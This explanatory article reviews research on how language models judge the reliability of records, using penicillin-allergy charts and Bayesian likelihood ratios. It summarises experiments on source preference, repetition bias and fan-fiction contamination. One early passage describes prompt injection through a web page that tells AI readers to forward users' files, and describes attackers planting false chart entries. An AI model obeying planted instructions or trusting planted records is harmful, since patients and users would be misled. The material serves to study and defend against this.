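# Teaching language models to weigh the reliability of the records they are given

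## Records, reliability and how much a report should count

Language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, often answer questions using documents they are given, such as a patient's chart, a server's log or a few web pages. Some of these documents are wrong, so the model has to determine how much weight to give each one.

A hospital chart may list a penicillin allergy and flag it as high risk. If a doctor asks a model which antibiotic to prescribe, the answer depends on whether the model treats the entry as true, and the entry is probably false. In *High-Risk Penicillin Reaction Flags in the Medical Record*, Novotny, Elmansy and colleagues (2025) compared the charts of patients with a documented penicillin allergy at a US allergy clinic with the results of allergy testing. The clinic tested 119 of these patients and found one who was allergic. Of the 118 who tested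 negative, 60 had a high-risk flag in the chart. The allergic patient had no such flag, but she needed an injection of epinephrine after her second dose of amoxicillin, a drug in the penicillin family.

### The vocabulary

A *record* is any document that someone gives a model as information to use, such as the chart, a log, a web page or the output of a software tool. The *context* is all the text a model has when it answers, including the records, the user's question and any standing instructions from the developer.

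*Learned knowledge* is what the model acquired in training, before it received the context (papers call it parametric knowledge, after the parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). Training has up to three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training adjusts it towards those that score well. The model learned in training that amoxicillin is a penicillin, but the information that this patient came out in a rash in 1994 can only come from the context.

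In many products, software selects the records automatically. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents for each question and the model answers from them. The search step ranks documents mainly by how well they match the question, so a false document can rank highly.

Three more terms concern how far to trust a record. *Provenance* is the record's author, institution and date, and the path by which it reached the reader. *Source reliability* is how often a source's claims of a given kind are true. It can vary within one source, since an intensive-care team may be excellent on this morning's blood pressure and poor on a childhood rash. *Error likelihood* is the probability that one particular entry is wrong, given its kind, its source and the rest of the record. An entry can have a high error likelihood even when its source is reliable. For example, a clinic's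 allergy entries may be right 95% of the time, but its entry for a penicillin allergy is almost certainly wrong if the same chart shows that the patient finished a course of amoxicillin last spring without trouble.

### False claims and hidden instructions

Judging whether a record is true is a different problem from *prompt injection*, in which someone hides an instruction in a document in the hope that a model will obey it. For example, a web page might contain an instruction for any AI reader to forward the user's files to a stranger. That instruction is neither true nor false, and a model can follow a flat rule against taking orders from retrieved text. A flat rule against believing claims would not work, because a model has to believe some of the claims in a chart to make use of it.

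The two problems overlap in one case, when an attacker falsifies a record. An attacker who wants a patient to get the wrong drug can write a false allergy entry instead of an instruction, and a model that always refuses an attacker's instructions would still be vulnerable.

Most false entries are honest mistakes. *Widening access to penicillin allergy assessment in the United Kingdom*, a 2026 proposal for the National Health Service, traces many wrong penicillin labels to clinicians who mistook a symptom of the infection, or an ordinary side effect, for an allergic reaction. One can hope to measure how often such errors happen. This is harder for planted falsehoods, because whoever plants one chooses the place where it will do the most damage and takes care to reproduce the usual signs of a good record. A low error rate among last year's entries is also a poor guide to the reliability of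 this year's if somebody has since started tampering.

### Who is speaking, and does it hold together

People face the same difficulty whenever they listen to each other. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have a suite of mental mechanisms for coping with the risk of being "accidentally or intentionally misinformed". They divide the considerations into those about the source (who to believe) and those about the content (what to believe).

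To be a reliable source, an informant must be competent, meaning that she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning that she intends to share it. Both vary with topic and circumstance. The paper's example is a friend who is generally trustworthy about Japanese prints but less so when she is selling one. A record can be wrong because its writer lacked competence, as in an honest charting mistake, or benevolence, as in a planted entry.

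Whether to believe a claim depends partly on its content. A few claims are believable from anyone, such as a logical proof, and a few from no one, such as a spoken "I am mute". Most fall in between, and the hearer tests them against what he already believes. Suppose you think that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy, whom you trust, tells you he is 22. Becoming a doctor takes longer than that, so either Lucy is wrong or Gil is not a doctor. Coherence alone does not settle which, so you have to weigh how firmly you held each belief. Language model researchers call such a clash a *knowledge conflict*, whether it is between two records or between a record and the model's learned knowledge.

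For the allergy entry, source vigilance means checking whether an allergist made it after a test or a clerk moved it from an older system. Content vigilance means checking whether the described reaction sounds like an allergy and whether it fits the prescriptions further down the chart. Sperber and colleagues insist that vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust and is the opposite of blind trust.

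Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, apply the distinction to language models, but they describe the content question as whether a claim is internally consistent. The original question is broader, because it also covers whether the claim fits with everything relevant the hearer knows. A model can make both checks. It can tell from the claim alone that a confidence interval is far too narrow for its sample, but it has to know what amoxicillin is to see that the amoxicillin course is evidence against the allergy.

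A model that sees only text has trouble judging a record's source, because a line naming a note's author as a consultant allergist is itself part of the record, and anyone can type it. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about users who argue with a model, noting that anyone can claim expertise whether or not they have it, so a listener learns little from the claim unless the two sides want the same thing. Provenance is worth much more when someone other than the author attaches it, as when a hospital system stamps each entry with the account that made it.

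### The weight of one report

Bayes' rule turns "how much should this count?" into a sum. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(report | true) / P(report | false)

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the reader sees the report. P(report | true) is the probability that a report like this one would appear if the claim were true, and P(report | false) is the probability that it would appear if the claim were false. The first probability divided by the second is called the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the report is uninformative, and the further the ratio rises above 1, the more the report supports the claim.

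Suppose, using made-up figures for the allergy example, that 10% of patients are allergic to penicillin. Charts list the allergy for 90% of the patients who have it and 5% of those who do not.

- The prior odds are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9.
- The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18.
- The posterior odds are 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of about 67%.

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are allergic, and 90 of those have an allergy entry in their charts. Of the 900 who are not allergic, 45 have an entry, so 90 of the 135 entries are right. Only one allergic patient in ten lacks an entry, and only one non-allergic patient in twenty has a false one, but a third of the entries are still wrong because non-allergic patients outnumber allergic ones nine to one.

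Vigilance about the source mostly affects the likelihood ratio, while vigilance about the claim, which draws on background knowledge, mostly affects the prior. The wording of the entry also affects the likelihood ratio, because the "report" in the formula is the whole text, not just the fact that an allergy is listed. "Hives and wheezing ten minutes after the first dose" is much more likely to appear when the allergy is real than when it isn't. "Upset stomach" is about equally likely either way, or less likely when the allergy is real, so its ratio should be near 1 or below it.

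The made-up figures make charts look more reliable than they are. According to Dore, Otto and colleagues (2025), in *Clearance of penicillin allergies via direct oral provocation testing (DOPT)*, 10–15% of the US population report a penicillin allergy and fewer than 1% have one. If the true rate is 1%, 10% of people have an entry, and charts still record 90% of real cases, then about 9% of non-allergic people must also have an entry. The likelihood ratio is then a little under 10, and a person with one entry has about a 9% probability of being allergic. Because the ratio has only halved, most of the fall from 67% comes from the lower prior, which is easy to overlook when focusing on the chart's reliability.

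Testing gives similar or lower figures. Tam, Boothman and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring spurious penicillin allergy prevalence in general practices in North Wales*, put the share of people with a reported allergy who are truly allergic at 5%. Ouranos, Mylonakis and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of Positive Penicillin Allergy Testing in Hospitalized Adult Patients*, pooled 46 studies and found that 3.15% of patients tested positive by skin test and 1.19% by a supervised oral dose. These rates may be somewhat too low for labelled patients in general, since doctors give the oral dose directly to people whose histories look mild. In one large hospital study, described in CIDRAP's *Studies support use of direct oral challenge for penicillin allergy delabeling*, only 1,573 of 5,121 assessed patients took the oral dose.

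By the same formula, the high-risk flag is weak evidence of an allergy. In the clinic that Novotny and colleagues studied, about half of the patients who tested negative had the flag, so P(flag | not allergic) is about 0.5. Even if every allergic patient had the flag, the likelihood ratio would be only about 2.

### A second entry, and a copy of the first

In the made-up example, another hospital's chart might also list the allergy. If its staff reached that conclusion on their own, with the same error rates, the reader multiplies the odds by 18 again. The odds go from 2:1 to 36:1, and the probability rises to about 97%.

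Suppose instead that a clerk at the second hospital copied the entry from the first. The right ratio for the second entry is the probability of seeing it if the allergy is real divided by the probability of seeing it if the allergy is not real, given in both cases that the first entry exists. The clerk would have copied the entry either way, so the ratio is 1 / 1, the odds stay at 2 to 1, and the probability that the allergy is real stays at 67%. Ten more copies wouldn't change that probability either, though repetition may affect a model's answer in practice.

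Two records are not necessarily independent just because neither was copied from the other. Two doctors may each ask a patient about allergies, write down the reply in their own words, and never see each other's notes. If the patient is mistaken, both notes are wrong for the same reason. Patients can hold such mistaken beliefs even after seeing evidence against them. *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows*, a 2026 review, describes a follow-up in which 23 of 351 respondents still considered themselves allergic six months after a study of penicillin testing. A few may have had reason to, since some participants reported new reactions. Any new doctor who asked the others about allergies would have recorded the same error again.

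### Believing everything and doubting everything

*Uncritical acceptance* means repeating or acting on a record's claim without discounting it for signs that it is unreliable. This amounts to setting P(report | false) to zero, which makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so a single entry produces certainty whatever the prior. *Blanket scepticism* means lowering trust in sound and unsound records alike. At its extreme, it sets every likelihood ratio to 1, so the reader's estimate stays at the initial 10%.

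Among the 1,000 patients above, a reader who believes every entry withholds penicillin from 45 people who could safely take it, while one who ignores every entry prescribes it to 90 people who are allergic. The first mistake also harms patients, though the second looks worse. *Epidemiology of penicillin allergy labels in a general Swedish population* (Csuth, Jenmalm and Garvey, 2026) lists overuse of broad-spectrum antibiotics, longer hospital stays and higher mortality among the outcomes associated with a penicillin allergy label.

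Milder doubt has the same problem if it is applied equally to all records. Suppose clinic A has the error rates given above, with a ratio of 18, while clinic B lists an allergy for 90% of allergic patients and 45% of the others, a ratio of 2. One allergy entry from A should bring the reader's probability of an allergy to 67%, and one from B to only 18%. A reader who applies A's ratio to both clinics will trust B's entries far too much, while one who applies B's ratio to both will discard most of the information in A's. Any ratio in between is wrong for both clinics. The reader needs *selective discernment*, which means lower trust in the unsound records and undiminished trust in the sound ones, and that requires some way of telling A from B.

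Basta and colleagues measure a model's ability to tell right challenges from wrong ones separately from its general reluctance to yield. They used simulated users to challenge a model's answers, and recorded how often it gave way when the user was right (H) and when the user was wrong (F). Sensitivity is z(H) − z(F), where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. It measures how much more readily the model yields to users who are right. Bias is −½[z(H) + z(F)], the model's general reluctance to yield. For example, a model that gives way to 90% of right challenges and 50% of wrong ones has the same sensitivity, about 1.28, as a model that gives way to 50% and 10%. The second model is more stubborn, so it would look much safer if only the wrong challenges were counted. When Basta and colleagues told seven models to revise an answer only on verifiable evidence, the instruction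 mostly shifted the bias, and it improved sensitivity in one model.

Pradhan and Goley found much the same with sources instead of users. They gave six models a message thread in which four sources disagreed and one of them backed its estimate with statistics, either valid or impossible. They scored the model's reliance on that source from 0 (it followed the others) to 1 (it followed this source). A prompt naming the exact statistical checks to run cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's reliance by 0.45 when the statistics were impossible, but also by 0.30 when they were valid. They conclude that no prompt produced selective discernment, which seems a little too strong for two of the models. A plainer prompt to verify the statistics lowered Claude Opus 4.5's reliance by 0.24 when they were impossible and 0.05 when they were valid. The prompt with the full list of checks lowered GPT-5.4's reliance by 0.22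 and 0.04 respectively. In most of the other cases, the prompts either had little effect or reduced reliance on valid statistics almost as much as on impossible ones.

### The numbers a reader does not have

All the arithmetic so far assumed known error rates and a known history for each entry. The next table keeps the 10% prior and the 90% rate of catching real allergies, and varies the rest. Each figure is the probability that the patient is allergic.

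| Chance that a chart lists an allergy the patient does not have | One entry, or one entry and a known copy | Two entries, with an even chance that the second is a copy | Two independent entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 67% | 78% | 97% |
| 20% | 33% | 44% | 69% |

If a reader knows only that the false-listing rate is between 1% and 20%, a single entry could make the allergy anything from unlikely to very likely. The middle column assumes an even chance that the second entry was copied from the first. In the 5% row it gives 78%, which is closer to the 67% for a plain copy than to the 97% for an independent entry. This is because a copy is certain to match the first entry, while an independent false entry would be rare, so if the allergy is not real, copying is by far the most likely explanation for seeing two entries.

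Real charts often lack the information needed to judge an entry's reliability. Csuth and colleagues examined 30,250 penicillin allergy labels in three Swedish regions. The symptoms were unclear in 45% of them, so nobody could judge those claims by their content. Among the 22,736 labels in the newer, standardised format, 43% had no clear author, mostly because staff had re-registered them from older record systems. A reader can only guess the likelihood ratio for such an entry and how many times it has passed from one system to another.

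Copying text in medical records is also routine. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, reviewed 173 progress notes by trainee doctors in one intensive-care unit. Every note contained copied text, and 46% contained text that another author had written. The researchers could see this because the hospital's software logs the origin of each character. A model that receives only the finished note has no such log, and when two passages agree, one may be a copy of the other. Corrections can also be reversed. *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows* cites a cohort in which researchers completed follow-up on 88 patients after clinicians removed their penicillin allergy labels. Within a year, 15 of them wrongly had the label again.

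So a reader can seldom do the calculation exactly, and a reasonable answer can still turn out false. In *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, Kubsch (2026) proposes judging people's trust in AI output by the evidence they hold, not by the system's true reliability, which they can't see. On that view, a reader who accepts a false claim is still well calibrated if nothing he knows gives him reason to doubt it. Accepting a claim because it sounded confident is bad calibration, even if the claim is true. The same standard suits a model reading a chart. It can estimate an error rate for similar entries, perhaps from how often separate sources agree (although copying inflates agreement), look for signs that entries share an origin, and give a range where the evidence supports only a range. In the penicillin case, it can also recommend an allergy test, which is better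 evidence than another reading of the chart.

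## How models judge a record by its source

Most records include some sign of their source, such as a web address, a newspaper's name or a username. When two records disagree about something the model never learned in training, this label may be the model's only basis for choosing between them. Researchers can measure the label's effect by keeping the claim the same, changing the label, and checking whether the model's answer changes.

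*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models came from four families (Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3) and were all from 2024 or 2025. The researchers invented 373 people, buildings, organisations and other entities, then changed one fact about them at a time, such as a date of birth or a headquarters, to an equally plausible alternative. This produced 7,440 conflicts between two versions of a fact. Because the entities don't exist, the models can't use learned knowledge to tell which version is right.

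The model saw the two versions as tables and answered a question about the disputed fact by choosing A or B. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to each letter, first with no sources and then with a source on each table. The preference for the source of version A is

source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

Suppose a model gives version A a probability of 55% when neither table has a source, and 70% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user. The model's preference for the agency is the difference, 15 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes any preference for A unrelated to the source. Models also tend to favour an option because of its position, so the researchers presented every conflict in both orders.

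The sources were invented too. The newspapers had names like "The [place] Herald", the social media users had names like @GrantedMortal7505, and the private individuals had common American first names and surnames. None of them had a reputation, so any preference the model showed had to come from the type of source.

### Government, newspapers and individuals

Every model preferred a claim from a government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user to a claim marked "No source available". When both claims had a source, 11 of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. In the combined ranking, government agencies came first, newspapers second and both kinds of individual below them. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. A person's age, gender or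 academic title made little difference.

The models may prefer government sources partly because the researchers matched each agency to its subject. They attributed facts about a person, for example, to a civil registry, which records births and so is a better source for a date of birth than a newspaper. The experiment can't separate a preference for government in general from a preference for the agency that keeps the relevant records.

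The models usually picked a version even when they could decline to answer. Schuster and colleagues repeated the experiment with a third option, "Can't be answered", which is correct when neither table has a source. Eight of the 13 models gave this option a probability below 10% when neither table had one.

The researchers also asked the 13 models directly which sources they find credible, using 15 comparisons per model, or 195 cases in total. In 139 cases, the stated judgement went in the same direction as the model's behaviour but was significantly stronger, and in 38 it went in the opposite direction. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B were the only models that favoured younger people over older ones when resolving conflicts, and both reversed this when asked directly. Models also agreed with each other more in their stated judgements than in their behaviour. A questionnaire about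 sources therefore makes models look more decisive and more alike than they are when they use records.

### The same claim twice

Schuster and colleagues also tested whether models distinguish a second independent report from a copy of the first. They set one government agency's claim against a claim from social media users, the least preferred type of source. They presented the users' claim in three ways and measured how far each shifted the average preference, compared with a single user's claim shown once.

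| What the model saw on the social media side | Number of users | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| One user's table, shown twice | 1 | 30.0 points |
| Two users' identical tables, shown separately | 2 | 33.9 points |
| One table with two users named above it | 2 | 6.2 points |

Showing the table twice made every model switch from the agency to social media, whether the second table came from a new user or the same one. When two users shared one table, the models stayed with the agency.

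The copy shifted the preference by 30 points, while naming a second user above the same table shifted it by only 6, and replacing the copy with a second user's table added only 4. The models responded mostly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it, which is nearly the reverse of what a careful reader would do. In most cases, the models also preferred a repeated claim with no source to a claim with one. People show a similar weakness, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. They rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before. A model reading a medical chart could give a false allergy entry more weight each time the entry was copied.

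The researchers told the models to identify which sources supported each option, assess their credibility, and not let simple repetition influence the choice. This instruction reduced the effect of repetition, and reduced it more for one user's repeated table than for two users who agreed, as it should. In most cases, however, the original ranking of sources still didn't hold. One possible reason is that the models had to answer with a single letter, which left no room to write out the reasoning steps in the instruction. A model that reasons before it answers might follow the instruction better.

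### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues then tried to train the effect away in one of their smallest models, Gemma 3 4B. They used distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. The teacher was the original model, and the student was the same model with a small set of extra trainable parameters. The teacher received each conflict without repetition. The student received that version and one in which a table appeared twice, and training pushed both of its answers towards the teacher's.

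Training works by reducing a quantity called the loss, which in this case was

loss = 0.2 × KL(teacher, no repeat ‖ student, no repeat) + 0.8 × KL(teacher, no repeat ‖ student, repeat)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the original ones, and the second penalises the student for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

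As a hypothetical example, suppose the teacher gives the agency's version a probability of 70%, while the student gives it 65% without repetition and 35% with repetition. The two divergences are about 0.006 and 0.25. After weighting, they contribute 0.001 and 0.20 to the loss, so training mostly corrects the student's answer in the case with repetition. The researchers finished with 200 training steps on only the term without repetition, to preserve more of the original preferences.

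Researchers trained a model on conflicts between newspapers and private individuals, then tested it on government agencies and social media users, and on invented entities that were not in the training data. They also prompted the trained model to consider the sources. Repeating an unsourced claim shifted the original model's preference against a government agency by 45.9 points, but shifted the trained model's by 9.55 points, a reduction of 79.2%. When nothing was repeated, the trained model kept 72.5% of the original preference for the agency, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. That remaining preference was larger than the shift from repetition, so on average a repeated claim no longer overturned it. Against social media users, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%, from 33.2 points to 7.2.

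These improvements are large, but they are on an easy version of the problem. As Schuster and colleagues acknowledge, software can delete exact copies of a table before the model sees them. Copies in real document collections are often partial or reworded, and the researchers don't know whether the training would carry over to them.

The training may also go too far, teaching the model to discount some genuine second sources along with the copies. Two users who agree in separate tables look almost the same to the model as one user whose table appears twice. After training, the model treated agreement in separate tables more like agreement within one table, which had barely influenced the original models.

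### Popular sources and reliable ones

The training preserves whatever ranking of sources a model already has, so it is useful only if that ranking is good. Testing the ranking requires real sources, since invented newspapers have no history of being right or wrong. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) used 132 real news sites in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. Each site has a reliability score, which combines several existing ratings, and a popularity score based on links from other websites. The researchers chose equal numbers of more and less reliable sites at each of three levels of popularity to separate the effects of reliability and popularity.

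In their test, Learn2Discern, they asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as the teacher-to-pupil ratio in Angola in 1984, and recorded its answer, P₁. They then told the model that one of the news sites had given the answer C, asked again, and recorded the new answer, P₂. C was the true answer T multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, so most of the claims were false. Because reliable and unreliable sites made false claims equally often, the effect of the source couldn't be confused with the effect of the claim.

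The researchers proposed three axioms for how a model should behave and a measure for each. Two of the measures use Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, which is 1 when two quantities always rise together, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one always falls as the other rises.

- **Source discernment.** A model should change its answer more for a more reliable source. If Δ = |P₁ − P₂| is the size of the change and R is the source's reliability, source discernment is ρ(Δ, R).
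- **Truth discernment.** A model should change its answer more when the claim would bring it closer to the truth. The possible improvement is I = |P₁ − T| − |C − T|, and truth discernment is ρ(Δ, I).
- **Correct defence.** A model whose first answer is right should keep it when it meets a false claim. The measure is 1 − P(P₂ ≠ P₁ | P₁ = T, C ≠ T), the share of such cases in which the answer stays the same.

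Suppose the true answer is 40 and the model first answers 50. If a site gives 20, then I = 10 − 20 = −10, and the model should hardly change its answer. If the site gives 40, then I = 10 − 0 = 10, and the model should change its answer more.

Across 13 models and about 670,000 trials, source discernment ranged from 0.02 to 0.06, barely above chance. Truth discernment ranged from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5, and correct defence ranged from 53% to 92% for the same two models. When a model's first answer was wrong and it changed its answer, it moved away from the truth slightly more often than towards it (22.1% of all trials against 21.3%). In another 8.2% of trials, the model gave up a correct answer.

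The size of the change had a correlation of 0.07 with the source's popularity and 0.03 with its reliability. The finding that models rely on popularity about twice as much as on reliability is based on these numbers, but both are so small that a better summary would be that models mostly ignored which site was the source.

The correlations probably understate how sensitive the models are. Some answers are below ten and others are in the millions, so the size of a change depends heavily on the question, which obscures the influence of the source. To avoid this problem, Ashkinaze and colleagues also compared pairs of trials with the same question and multiplier, and counted how often the model changed its answer more for the more reliable site. The result was 51% or 52% for every model, where 50% is chance. Counting ties as half pulls this figure towards 50%, but the effect still looks very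 small.

Low truth discernment is easier to excuse, because a model that lacks information about the number of pupils per teacher in Angola in 1984 can't identify which claims would improve its answer. Knowing a source's reliability should help most on such questions, but the models made better use of outside claims on the question sets where their first answers were already more accurate.

Larger and newer models did better than smaller and older ones on truth discernment and correct defence, but not on source discernment. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model check a claim against what it knows, while judging a site requires knowledge of that site, which training may not supply. GPT-5 was the newest model tested, and much stronger ones have come out since. Because source discernment showed no trend up to GPT-5, there is reason to measure it in the newer models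 before assuming that it has improved.

### Knowing which sources are good, and using it

A model could fail to favour reliable sites because it can't identify them, or because it can but doesn't use that information. To separate these causes, Ashkinaze and colleagues prompted models to rate a site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering, then to change their answer a lot for a highly reliable source and very little for an unreliable one. The ratings correlated moderately with the sites' actual reliability scores (0.41). The size of the change also correlated only moderately with the model's own rating (0.46), even though the models were instructed to follow that rating. The models therefore showed both failures. Source discernment under this prompt was 0.089, higher than the unaided scores but still low.

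The correlation could not have risen to 0.46 if differences between questions alone kept it near zero, so this result also partly resolves the concern about the measure.

Three other prompts had mixed effects. Asking the model to reason step by step improved two of the measures related to truth. Asking it to check whether its original answer was correct improved correct defence. A prompt describing a Bayesian update, in which the source's reliability sets the strength of the evidence, raised source discernment but made the models change their answers too much and abandon more correct ones, so explaining the right procedure to a model evidently doesn't ensure that it adjusts its answers by the right amount.

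The models in Learn2Discern might also ignore the site because they doubt the user, whose word is their only evidence that the site made the claim. The paper tested this on GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini by telling them that a web search had verified the claim, or by presenting the claim as a retrieved snippet. Source discernment stayed between 0.00 and 0.04.

Models seem better at recognising prominent sites. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) asked five open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to judge the authority of 10,000 web domains. They compared the models' judgements with PageRank, a score that rises when many important pages link to a site. The best correlation, from Qwen3 32B, was 0.75.

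PageRank measures popularity, and Ashkinaze and colleagues used a version of it that way in Learn2Discern, where popularity is a distraction. AuthorityBench instead uses PageRank to determine the correct answers. Yao and colleagues accept that it is an imperfect guide, since a respected specialist blog can score below a mainstream news aggregator, and some official websites score poorly because few pages link to them. Their result shows that models can identify prominent sites, but it is weaker evidence that they can identify accurate ones.

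Giving the models text from each site usually made their rankings worse. When Llama 3 8B scored a list of ten domains, its scores had a correlation with PageRank of 0.66 from the names alone and 0.27 with the text added. With the text, the models seem to have made less use of the information in the names. Text was more useful for choosing between two sites with nearly equal scores. On those pairs, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3 32B from 36% to 75% when the model scored the two sites together.

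Judging by prominence can still improve answers. Yao and colleagues wrote 120 yes/no questions on topics such as medicine and current affairs, and collected ten web pages for each, mixing sites with high and low PageRank. Without filtering, the models answered between 51% and 58% of the questions correctly. The researchers then had each model score the pages' web addresses for authority and answer from only the top one, three or five pages. Accuracy rose to between 63% and 77%. Choosing the pages most relevant to the question often gave lower accuracy than not filtering.

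The questions probably exaggerate the benefit of following popularity, because they came from subjects in which obscure sites often publish plausible errors. Learn2Discern probably exaggerates the harm, because it includes as many unreliable sites as reliable ones at every level of popularity, whereas popular sites may be more reliable than obscure ones on the web as a whole.

Another advantage of the filter is that the model can't copy from a page that has been removed. A prompt leaves every page in the context, so the model has to rate each source and then keep acting on that rating while it writes.

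### When the only source is a bad one

How well a model uses its knowledge of sources depends heavily on whether a better source is available. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined this in *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy), using documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters. GPT-4o wrote the documents in the style of sources ranging from the Encyclopedia Britannica to Reddit, fan fiction and anonymous conspiratorial rants, and each had a matching web address or other source label. Every prompt to the tested models included an instruction to disregard untrustworthy sources.

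The test has three tasks. In the first, an untrustworthy document contains the only answer to a question, and the model should reply that it doesn't know. In the second, a trustworthy document and an untrustworthy one give different answers, and the model should use the trustworthy one. In the third, the model writes a factual summary from two such documents and should leave out anything that appears only in the untrustworthy one. The table gives the failure rates when the untrustworthy source is fan fiction and the trustworthy source, in the tasks that have one, is the encyclopedia.

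| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fan fiction has an answer | 99.8% | 71.3% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| The fan fiction contradicts the encyclopedia | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Summary using both documents | 29.5% | 6.7% | 33.5% | 48.7% |

These were leading models in mid-2025, and the figures may not hold for current ones, but the contrast between the first two rows is still informative. OpenAI's o3 almost always chose the encyclopedia over the fan fiction, so it could tell them apart. Yet when the fan fiction was its only source, o3 repeated the story's figure as fact nearly every time, despite an instruction to abstain if it had no reliable source.

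Choosing between two sources requires only a ranking of their likelihood ratios, while deciding whether to rely on a lone source requires a rough estimate of its ratio. Schuster and colleagues measured preferences between two claims, which is the first task. Learn2Discern is closer to the second, because the model has a single outside source and must decide how far to move in response. This difference may explain why models look fairly sensible in one experiment and nearly indifferent to sources in the other.

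Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, resolved contradictions much better than the others but were less reliable in longer pieces of writing. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly noted at the start that fan fiction is creative writing and that it should use the document with caution, but it did not apply this caution when writing the summary. Its draft alluded to grants that only the story mentioned, and the final version named a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that also came from the story.

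Ahdritz and Kleiman also tested models on pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from a site that fact-checkers had marked as unreliable. They inserted a small contradiction into each pair, such as a disagreement over the colour of someone's shirt. Reuters may not be an authority on such details, but it was the better of the two sources. The failure rate was 29% for GPT-4o and 24% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini often replied that it didn't know, which counted as a failure. When asked to elaborate, it typically explained that the articles disagreed and that Reuters was more trustworthy, but still gave no answer.

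### How far a track record extends

So far the models have judged sources by type or reputation. Sometimes a reader has better evidence, such as a list of the source's past claims and whether each turned out to be true. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) tested how far models extend such a track record to other subjects.

The experiment is set in a fictional village where two men, Oren and Teo, forecast each week which of two levels a river will reach. A log in the prompt shows 20 weeks of forecasts and results. One man was right in 18 weeks and the other in 10, and Guan varied which name had the better record. The model then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely various claims were to be true when one man or the other endorsed them. The gap between the ratings for the two men measures how much their forecasting records affect the model's judgment.

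The stronger river forecaster is right about 90% of the time. The weaker one was right in 10 weeks out of 20, which is no better than chance on a two-way forecast. If both outcomes of a new forecast were equally likely beforehand, the ratings should be around 90 and 50, a gap of 40 points, or a little less because 20 weeks is a short record. Qwen3.5 27B had a gap of 41 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of 38. Every model chose the stronger forecaster at least 96% of the time when Guan asked which man to consult, but GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B had gaps of only 19 and 16, so here too picking the better source was easier than giving it the right weight.

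Guan then tested the models on claims that no one in the village could check. Each claim explained a local event and had two versions, one with a natural cause and one with a spiritual cause. A recurring fever, for example, came either from conditions in the goat pens or from the spirits of the burial ground. Five of the six models still gave the stronger forecaster an advantage of 18 to 30 points for natural causes, but only 6 points or less for spiritual ones. The sixth, Llama, gave almost no advantage for either.

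The gap for spiritual causes may have been small only because the models found such claims too unlikely for any endorsement to help. In the main experiment, they gave these claims 7 points or less when nobody endorsed them. Guan therefore ran a second version in which the model answered as a lifelong resident of a village where people believe in spirits, and the same claims started between 26 and 63 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, the record still added only 5 to 9 points to spiritual claims, compared with 25 or 26 to natural ones. DeepSeek-V3 showed a smaller difference in the same direction. For Qwen the difference disappeared, so its earlier result may have come from the low starting point. This version used one response per prompt and eight pairs of claims, which is little data for comparing individual models.

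Guan focuses on the limit that models place on spiritual claims, but the results for natural claims deserve as much attention. GPT-5's gap was nearly the same for natural causes (20 points) as for new river forecasts (19), and so was DeepSeek's (30 and 29). Both models treated a good river forecaster as an authority on hidden natural causes in general, although forecasting a river well is weak evidence of knowing what causes fevers. A model that did the same with a medical chart might take a clinic's accurate blood pressure readings as a reason to believe its allergy entries.

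The forecaster's explanation of his success also mattered. When the stronger forecaster credited messages from a river spirit instead of a marked post in the water, his advantage on natural causes shrank by about 5 to 18 points in every model, although his track record was identical. Some of this may reflect the lack of a method that anyone could check, since for Haiku and Qwen, crediting an intuitive sense of the river reduced the advantage by at least as much. A record's description of its methods is partly content, but here it changed how much weight the models gave to a track record they could see for themselves.

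A separate experiment by Guan suggests that the match between source and subject also matters when models have no record to go on. The models rated vague New Age statements as more credible from a spiritual leader than from a scientist in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt format. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, without making them any more meaningful, the models favoured the scientist in ten of the twelve. People in an earlier study had favoured the scientist even for the New Age statements. Guan used only two statements of each kind, so the experiment shows that a source's advantage can reverse with the subject, but not how often it does.

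### Planted web pages

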